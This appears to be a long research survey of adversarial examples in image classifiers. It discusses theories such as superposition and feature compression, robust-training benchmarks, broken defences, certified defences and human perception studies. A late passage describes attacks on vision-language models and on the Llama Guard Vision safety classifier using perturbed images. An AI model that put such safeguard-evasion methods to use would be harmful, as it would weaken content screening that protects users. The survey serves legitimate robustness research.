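*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* acknowledges that reducing the dimension of the data before classification has not brought the expected robustness, which suggests that unused directions are not the whole problem. In Melamed's test on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made the network much harder to fool with perturbations that left the data's subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

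Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found them on their spheres, where the attack could not leave the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) investigates how much of networks' weakness they account for. In adversarial training, examples off the manifold seem to improve robustness, while those on it seem to improve accuracy on new data, according to Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*.

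The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against leftover random weights as the main cause. Two networks with different starting weights have different leftovers, so a perturbation that exploits the leftovers in one should rarely fool the other. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, many of the smallest adversarial examples did not transfer, but almost all of those at the usual budget of 8/255 did. The implicit bias that Frei and colleagues describe fits these larger ones better. Their perturbation is a combination of the cluster centres, so it is the same for every trained network and uses only directions in which the data vary. But their proof covers only two-layer networks on artificial clusters.

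## The view that networks represent concepts badly

Frei and colleagues traced a network's fragility to the way it responds to every cluster in its data at once. Three recent accounts attribute fragility to similar faults in how ordinary networks represent what they have learned. The proposed faults are that features overlap inside the network, that the network bases its decisions on too little of the input, and that it assigns far too many images to each class.

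### Features that share a direction

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that a feature such as "has whiskers" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any one input.

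Suppose a layer uses two numbers to store three features: whiskers, headlights and leaves. Whiskers have the direction (1, 0) and headlights the direction (0.6, 0.8). An image with whiskers of strength a, headlights of strength b and no leaves gives the activations (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). The network reads whisker strength from the first number, so headlights raise that reading too.

1. A photograph of a truck has headlights of strength 0.5 and no whiskers. The whisker reading is 0.3. Training has taught the network to ignore readings below 0.4, so it correctly finds no whiskers.
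2. An attacker raises the headlights to 0.8. The whisker reading rises to 0.48, and the network now detects whiskers.

With more features, each push can be much smaller. In a layer of 100 numbers, two random directions overlap by about 0.08 on average. If the layer stores 1,000 features, an attacker who pushes each one by 0.01, with the right sign, can change the reading of any one feature by about 0.8. Pushing only that feature would change its reading by 0.01. As in the linear argument, many small changes add up, but here they are spread across overlapping features instead of pixels.

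### Varying the overlap in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy model small enough for them to measure superposition exactly. The model compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100. It stores more features when they are absent more often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, with each feature present in 10% to 100% of inputs, and attacked them with an l2 budget of 10% of the average input's length.

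Models that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 for a second attack, which was computed directly from the weights. Vulnerability dipped when a model stored its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that each feature overlapped with only one other.

At the same sparsity, adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension than normally trained ones and were harder to attack. They were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so it seems to matter which features overlap as well as how many.

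The first experiment does not vary superposition alone, because changing how often features occur also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, have hidden the effect, because an input with fewer features activates fewer ReLUs that an attack can use.

Nobody yet knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether more robust networks have less of it. They used ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with l2 perturbation limits from 0 to 5. As a stand-in for superposition, they measured the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of features. The error was smaller for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but the error might also fall if a robust network's activations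 varied in fewer directions, whether or not its features overlapped.

They also counted how many autoencoder features each photograph activated in the network's last stage. The average was 126 for ordinary photographs and 351 after a PGD attack, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But the average was only 128 after the fast gradient sign method.

### Why robust training might reduce overlap

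In August 2026, Elimadi proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. Elimadi used the same toy model but made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 faint, with values up to 0.2. The faint features stood for non-robust ones.

Adversarially trained models discarded exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features, so adversarial training caused the loss there.

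The data made this outcome likely, though. When each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, Elimadi's settings give an attack budget of about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a faint feature can take. An attacker can overwrite such a feature completely, so a model trained on attacked inputs gains little by storing it. The toy model also has no classes to predict, so its faint features are fragile but not useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarially trained models discarded more features.

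### Predicting what an attack will change

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied overlap between the directions of whole classes. In their artificial task, each input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes k class scores from them.

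When m equalled k, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the others. The attack found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. When m was smaller than k, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same m numbers.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best perturbation from the class directions. PGD's perturbations pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This agreement is weak evidence, because the best l2 attack on a linear network follows the gradient, much as PGD does. The comparison between m = k and smaller values of m is stronger evidence about superposition.

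Correlations in the data may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. In the same task, when Stevinson and colleagues drew the evidence for each class independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they made neighbouring classes' evidence tend to appear together, in a fixed cyclic order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. So separately trained networks can share a weakness even if the attacked pattern is a side effect of how they store classes.

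For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They checked how well the overlaps between class directions predicted these changes in the scores of classes other than the original and target classes.

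| Numbers in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction worked well only in networks whose last activations varied mainly in a few directions. A strong penalty on large weights could produce a similar effect to a narrow layer. It reduced the number of main directions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

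Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool even though their last layer has far more than ten numbers, so crowding among the ten class directions is unlikely to be the main cause. Features in earlier layers may still overlap. ImageNet networks have less room. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, but that other causes can create them too.

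### Cleaner neurons than expected

Early evidence for superposition came from neurons (the single units of a layer) that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things to save room, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.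 Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reached a similar result by looking at what neurons add to a language model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Owen Lewis, who co-wrote the superposition paper, also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

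These findings weaken the superposition account in one respect. If networks that run short of capacity merge related things into broader concepts, toy models that pack unrelated features together are a poor guide to those networks. There is also less reason to expect heavy superposition in image classifiers.

But superposition is about directions, and directions can overlap even if every neuron responds to a single feature. Llama 3 8B, another language model, uses a list of 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words), so the directions for those tokens have to overlap, whatever the individual neurons respond to. Overlap also causes errors on inputs that combine features in ways ordinary data never do, so a neuron that seems to respond to one feature in ordinary text or photographs may still respond wrongly under attack. Comparing the robustness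 of the original and retrained InceptionV1 would help test whether mixed neurons are a major cause of adversarial examples. If they are, the retrained network should be much harder to fool.

### Deciding on too little of the input

According to the feature-compression account, a network uses only a small part of what separates two classes, so an attacker has to change only that part. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can be only 1/√d as robust as the best possible classifier, where d is the number of input features. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that is about 1/55.

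A short version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), gives the main theorem for an artificial task. Each data point starts as a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the last bit is its class. A matrix of random normal numbers mixes the bits into d features by multiplying each column of the matrix by one bit and adding up the results. The data contain all 2ᵈ combinations of bits. The network is linear and outputs exactly +1 or −1, correctly, for every one of them. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

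1. Flipping only the last bit moves an input by twice the length of one column, or about 2√d. Flipping other bits as well can shorten the move, but points of different classes still lie at least α√d apart, for some constant α.
2. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point therefore withstands any change shorter than half that distance.
3. The linear network's score must not depend on the other bits. Only one direction in input space is at right angles to all of their columns, so the network has to decide by the input's position along that direction.
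4. The last column is about √d long, but its component along that direction is a single normal draw, which is between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. An attacker who moves the input by slightly more than the size of that component changes the network's answer.

With 3,072 features, the last column is about 55 long, while the network's boundary is usually less than 2 away.

The theorem compares the network with a nearest-point classifier, which would have to choose among 2³⁰⁷² points, too many for any computer to check one by one. The gap may therefore reflect how hard robust classification is in this task as much as a fault in the network. The task also allows a linear network only one direction, whereas real data usually allow many accurate classifiers.

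For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues prove a weaker, local result. An attacker can make the network treat one input like a nearby one by adding only the part of the difference between them that lies along the gradients of the two class scores. That part is small if the gradients are almost at right angles to the difference. The theorem does not guarantee that they are, so the 1/√d factor does not follow for deep networks in general.

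The experiments in the short version mostly concern the linear case. Gao and colleagues trained ten networks on inputs with 12 features and compared the predicted and actual sizes of the attack, measured as fractions of the full difference. For nine networks, the two agreed to within 0.05, with actual fractions from 0.17 to 0.60. For the tenth, the predicted fraction was 0.07 and the actual one 0.78, but that network did not meet a condition of the theory. They also report that networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet fit their account.

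An earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), made the broader claim that a classifier is necessarily fragile when it compresses its input, for example from 784 pixels to ten scores. Compression alone cannot be the cause, because less fragile classifiers also compress their input. Adversarially trained networks compute the same ten scores from the same pixels, and even the nearest-point classifier reduces each input to one label. Fragility depends on which input directions affect the scores, and this makes the account similar to boundary tilting.

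### Classes that take in almost everything

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold of "cat" as the set of all possible images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. Most of these images look nothing like cats. They reported that such sets extend in almost every direction of image space and proposed this as the origin of adversarial examples. If the "cat" region reaches nearly everywhere, every photograph of a dog is close to it.

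To collect samples from a region, they ran a version of PGD about a million times. Each run started from random noise, with every colour value drawn between 0 and 1. It then changed the image step by step to raise the probability of "cat", with no perturbation budget, until that probability passed 0.9.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

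(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, this gives 36/18 = 2. For D equal variances, it gives D.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value t with probability t⁻ᵈ, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The median ratio is 2 on a line but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Too few samples make the estimate too low, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the dimension of the networks' regions.

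| CIFAR-10 class regions | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| ordinarily trained network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |

A simple model connects dimension with distance. Suppose a class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space, with its centre at a random point of the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid's boundary is then about

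(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second covers any remaining gap in the others. With D = 3,072, d = 20 and R well above 2, the squared distance is about 509. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions.

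The formula also shows that high dimension alone does not bring an ellipsoid close. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but tiny radii is at a squared distance of about 512, no closer than a flat one. Even the simulated value of 50 is large for an adversarial example, since changing every feature by 8/255, the most that the usual budget allows, gives a squared distance of only about 3. The classes also cannot all fill most of the cube. Two classes cannot both have a probability above 0.9 for the same input, so the ten regions do not overlap and occupy at most a tenth of the cube on average.

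### How much of the dimension is the starting noise?

The search starts from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A million such images, left unchanged, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value reported for the ordinary network. The ratio is below 3,072 because a finite sample makes the measured variances slightly uneven. For ImageNet-sized images, which have 150,528 features, a million unchanged noise images would have a ratio of about 130,800, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50.

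Other results suggest the same explanation. The samples from ordinary networks still look like white noise, and the search hardly moves them. With CLIP, the measured dimension was about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". If the search had started from photographs of trucks, it would probably have ended at images that still looked like trucks, with a participation ratio not far above that of the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs when they measured distance, and found the class regions slightly closer than they were from noise.

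We can therefore infer little about the shape of the "cat" region from the high participation ratio. The ratio does show that a short step from almost any noise image leads to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat. This is a real failure, but it adds little to the fact that targeted attacks succeed.

In their main test, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robustness. The dimension of the class regions, measured by participation ratio, fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the class region rose from almost zero to about 600. A few samples from the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140. But the relation was loose in places, as one network with 43.2% robust accuracy had participation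 ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 and produced unrecognisable samples.

This correlation could arise because robustness lowers the measured dimension, rather than because high dimension causes fragility. With a robust network, the search has to alter the noise much more before it reaches a probability of 0.9. As it does so, the samples take on more of the patterns that the network associates with the class and vary in fewer directions. The fixed threshold probably adds to the effect. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability even to real photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so 0.9 is an unusually high score for a robust network.

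None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have lower-dimensional class regions. Training a network this way without adversarial examples, and then attacking it, would test whether lower dimension itself makes a network robust.

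## How far training and other defences remove the weakness

Better training should fully remove adversarial examples if they come from scarce data or from a bias in gradient descent, but no defence can if they follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space. The longest record for judging this is on CIFAR-10, where researchers have attacked defended networks at the same l-infinity budget, 8/255, since 2017.

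### Robust accuracy since 2017

Progress in ordinary training has not reduced the weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack cut the accuracy of nearly every model without robust training to below 10%.

Adversarial training has helped a lot. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2019, a network trained with extra unlabelled photographs had reached 59.5%. Later records relied on diffusion models to generate more pictures like those in the training data.

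| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD only) |
| 2023 | modified WideResNet | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | larger WideResNet | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers. The larger one from 2024 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of activations from their average in a network that has already had adversarial training. These deviations matter little for ordinary images but account for much of an attack's effect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard, whose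 newest model dates from 2024. The transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues).

Most of the recent gains seem to come from more data, larger networks and longer training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small network, a training method from 2020 gave 50.1% robust accuracy and one from 2025 gave 50.8%. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on nine generated images for every real CIFAR-10 image, rather than on real images alone. This raised its accuracy under PGD from 56.9% to 73.8% and its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. A larger transformer, trained five times as long as their baseline, gained another 3.7 points under AutoAttack.

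Robust accuracy is lower on harder image sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Bunzel puts the best entry at 44.8%. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is only 4/255, Bunzel gives the best entry 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model's robust accuracy as 58.9%. Both papers cite RobustBench, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

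Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. A one-step attack takes less, but the training can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a WideResNet with the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation size of 8/255. The network reached 84.9% accuracy on clean inputs but 0% under AutoAttack, although the same method had given 61.6% at 4/255. A modified one-step method avoided this collapse and reached 42.4% at 8/255.

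### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on test images from the size of the network and the amount of data:

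L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains at any scale. The formula also predicted the results for two generator settings left out of the fit.

With good images, the number of parameters and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computing power, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. More computing power and 500 million training images raised the score to 73.7%.

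The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. Matching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computing power used for the study's best network.

An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also covers only WideResNets trained in one way, and a better architecture or algorithm could have different constants. The plateau is somewhat better supported than the compute estimate, because a second formula that treats image quality differently gave a similar value for E (0.52 instead of 0.48).

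### Attacks that change what the image shows

To find out why the curve might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions. The team members then classified the originals too.

On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they also classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.3%.

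The 9.5% that people would get wrong is higher than the share of images that the attack spoiled, because the team members also made mistakes on the originals. Such mistakes probably account for a third or more of the errors. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four team members labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. Some had become too unclear to classify. In 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made the image look like that class.

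An image whose true class has changed should not count as an error by the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 percentage points. These figures depend on the judgements of three people who knew the purpose of the test. Still, they indicate that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is too large for some 32 × 32 photographs, at least when the attacker targets a robust network.

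### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a network with earlier robust networks, which hides how much clean accuracy it loses. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories with ordinary classifiers. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the average robust model loses, first compared with the best ordinary classifier and then with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

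| Images and budget | Robust models | Average robust accuracy | Loss against the best | Loss against a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column measures the loss from adversarial training more fairly, but about half of its matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the losses are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

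The most robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation limit of 8/255 average 93.7% accuracy on these images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. They misclassify 6.3% of unaltered images, more than twelve times the ordinary classifier's 0.5%. An operator who expects few attacks may prefer the ordinary model.

A system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest loss in this category, 4.3 points. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 95.8%, which is even closer to the best ordinary classifier and roughly equal to an ordinary WideResNet, although it used generated images.

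### Defences that only stopped the attack

Many other defences looked strong when their inventors tested them but failed against better attacks. The usual reason is gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient at an input no longer points towards the nearest ones. Extreme scores can cause this, as in Croce and Hein's tests, and so can randomness, which changes the gradient at every run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the problem and ways around it. For example, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs of a randomised defence.

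The same thing happened in 2024 with a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It classifies an image in three stages:

1. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions and adds random noise to each.
2. It attaches a separate classifier to several layers of the network, so that each layer gives its own scores.
3. It adjusts these scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, and takes the third-highest score for each class.

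The defence was worth taking seriously because it did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training, and because attacks aimed at a class such as "cat" produced patterns that looked like cats, which is typical of robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack by giving the defence a new last layer that guaranteed an adversarial example near every input. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defence was robust. They then built a stronger attack step by step and ran it on 100 images from each dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

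| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| the same, computed on a copy that simply averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| the same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| the same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third-highest-score rule had obscured the gradient. Replacing the rule with an average gave the attacker a smoother model, and adversarial examples made against that model also fooled the original defence.

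The first version of the attackers' report had a bug that allowed perturbations larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures above are corrected. They show that AutoAttack alone is not a sufficient test for a defence with unusual parts or randomness.

### Guarantees from random noise

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no attack within a budget can succeed. Randomised smoothing can do this for almost any classifier, though the classifier usually needs training on noisy images to remain accurate. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier would give the same class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. No change with an l2 norm below

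R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. The proof uses half-spaces, like the argument about concentration:

1. Moving the image by some distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance.
2. Of all regions that contain a share p of the cloud, a half-space loses copies fastest when the cloud moves straight towards its edge. The true region can do no worse.
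3. The edge of that half-space is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. Until the cloud has moved that far, more than half of the copies remain inside.

If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and 90% of noisy copies get the same class, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If all 1,000 copies get the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. The defence also has to run the network 1,000 times for each answer.

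These radii are small compared with the usual l-infinity attack, which can change all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, an l2 distance of 1.74. To guarantee safety at that distance with σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to give the same class to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1, 96% would be enough, but noise that strong hides most of the picture.

Another approach is to build a network whose scores provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. *LipShiFT* (2025) does this with a vision transformer and tests it at an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a tenth of 1.74. Even at this small budget, the network did not match the best existing certified networks on any of the three image sets tested. Certification therefore guarantees that a prediction will hold, but only against much smaller changes than those in the adversarial-training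 results.

### Large vision models and models that answer questions

Larger models trained on far more data have the same weakness. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, and LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, uses CLIP's image encoder. Wang and colleagues attacked both kinds of model with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. Within each group, they used only inputs that every model handled correctly, so accuracy before the attack was 100%.

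| Task | With the ordinary CLIP encoder | With encoders trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 0% | 3.5% to 30.4% |
| answering questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 85.3% to 91.1% |

Question answering looks much safer than classification, probably because the two tests measure different things. LEAF-CLIP, a hardened model, kept only 3.5% accuracy at classification, while LLaVA kept 87.3% at question answering with the encoder of the same name. Classification offers 1,000 possible answers, but a language model can often guess a short answer from the question alone.

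Weak attacks may also make these models look more robust than they are. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two models on 500 questions. With perturbations limited to 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's starting accuracy was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how the test presented the questions. When Fox and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should be able to push accuracy lower, so the attack was probably weak.

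Attacks with a specific goal have done more damage. Fox and colleagues describe earlier work in which altered images made a version of LLaVA produce text chosen by the attacker, with success rates above 80%. They also cite Meta's tests of Llama Guard Vision, which screens images and text for harmful content. In those tests, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. All these models have publicly available parameters, which makes white-box attacks possible, and all are well behind the leading systems of 2026.

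### What each explanation predicted about a cure

The geometric theorems predicted a limit on accuracy under attack that no training could overcome. A simpler explanation for the apparent limit near 90% on CIFAR-10 is that many of the images a classifier at that limit would still get wrong also confuse people. Concentration also leaves a lot of room for improvement. For a classifier with about 5% clean errors, Prescott and colleagues estimated that concentration forces only 6.3% of images to lie in or near an error region. The transformer of Wu and colleagues gets 4.2% of clean images wrong, and 25% wrong under attack.

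Schmidt and colleagues, who attributed the weakness to scarce data, made the most successful prediction. Adding generated images to the training data has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than new training methods have. But extra data helps this much only when combined with adversarial training. CLIP, which was trained without it, has a robust accuracy of 0%. This result fits Frei and colleagues' theory that ordinary gradient descent produces a fragile network however much data it has.

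The evidence for Bubeck and Sellke's argument about network size is weaker. Larger networks do better when they are also trained on more data, but the 79-million-parameter network did better than one more than three times its size.

If networks gain accuracy from fragile patterns, robust training should lower clean accuracy, and in Bunzel's comparison it nearly always does. Much of this loss has so far come from training on too few examples, since more data raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some of the loss may be permanent, because no robust network has come close to 99.5% clean accuracy. In an artificial task designed by Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data can reduce the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

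Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that networks linear enough to train easily would be too linear to resist attack. Modern robust networks still consist mainly of weighted sums with simple nonlinear units between them, so this design allows large gains in robustness, although it may contribute to the remaining errors.

No defence has yet come from the explanations based on overlapping features and oversized class regions. MeanSparse comes closest to testing them because it acts directly on a network's activations. However, it depends on adversarial training and raises robust accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

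## Whether people are fooled too

Testing people on adversarial examples is one way to tell whether the weakness lies in the networks or in the task. People classify photographs well, so if they resist the perturbations that fool networks, a good classifier can avoid at least that kind of fragility.

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. Researchers instead make perturbations against networks and check whether they transfer to people.

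### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering black-and-white noise. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the perturbations more likely to transfer to people, the researchers optimised each one against ten ImageNet networks together, and gave each network a first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The l-infinity budget was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see the perturbation, but with enough time they generally still recognised the original object.

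As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. This version fooled two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the control, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

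A perturbation could cause mistakes just by hiding useful detail, so Elsayed and colleagues also tried pictures that belonged to neither class. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" (with a budget of 40/255) and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance, but the bias was significant only among the faster answers.

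Hidden detail may still explain part of the first result. In a follow-up with 50 people and no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people usually aren't fooled when they have time to look. The brain has many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lacked, and these may correct the first impression. Alternatively, people may still be vulnerable to perturbations that an attack on such networks cannot find.

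### Small changes and no time limit

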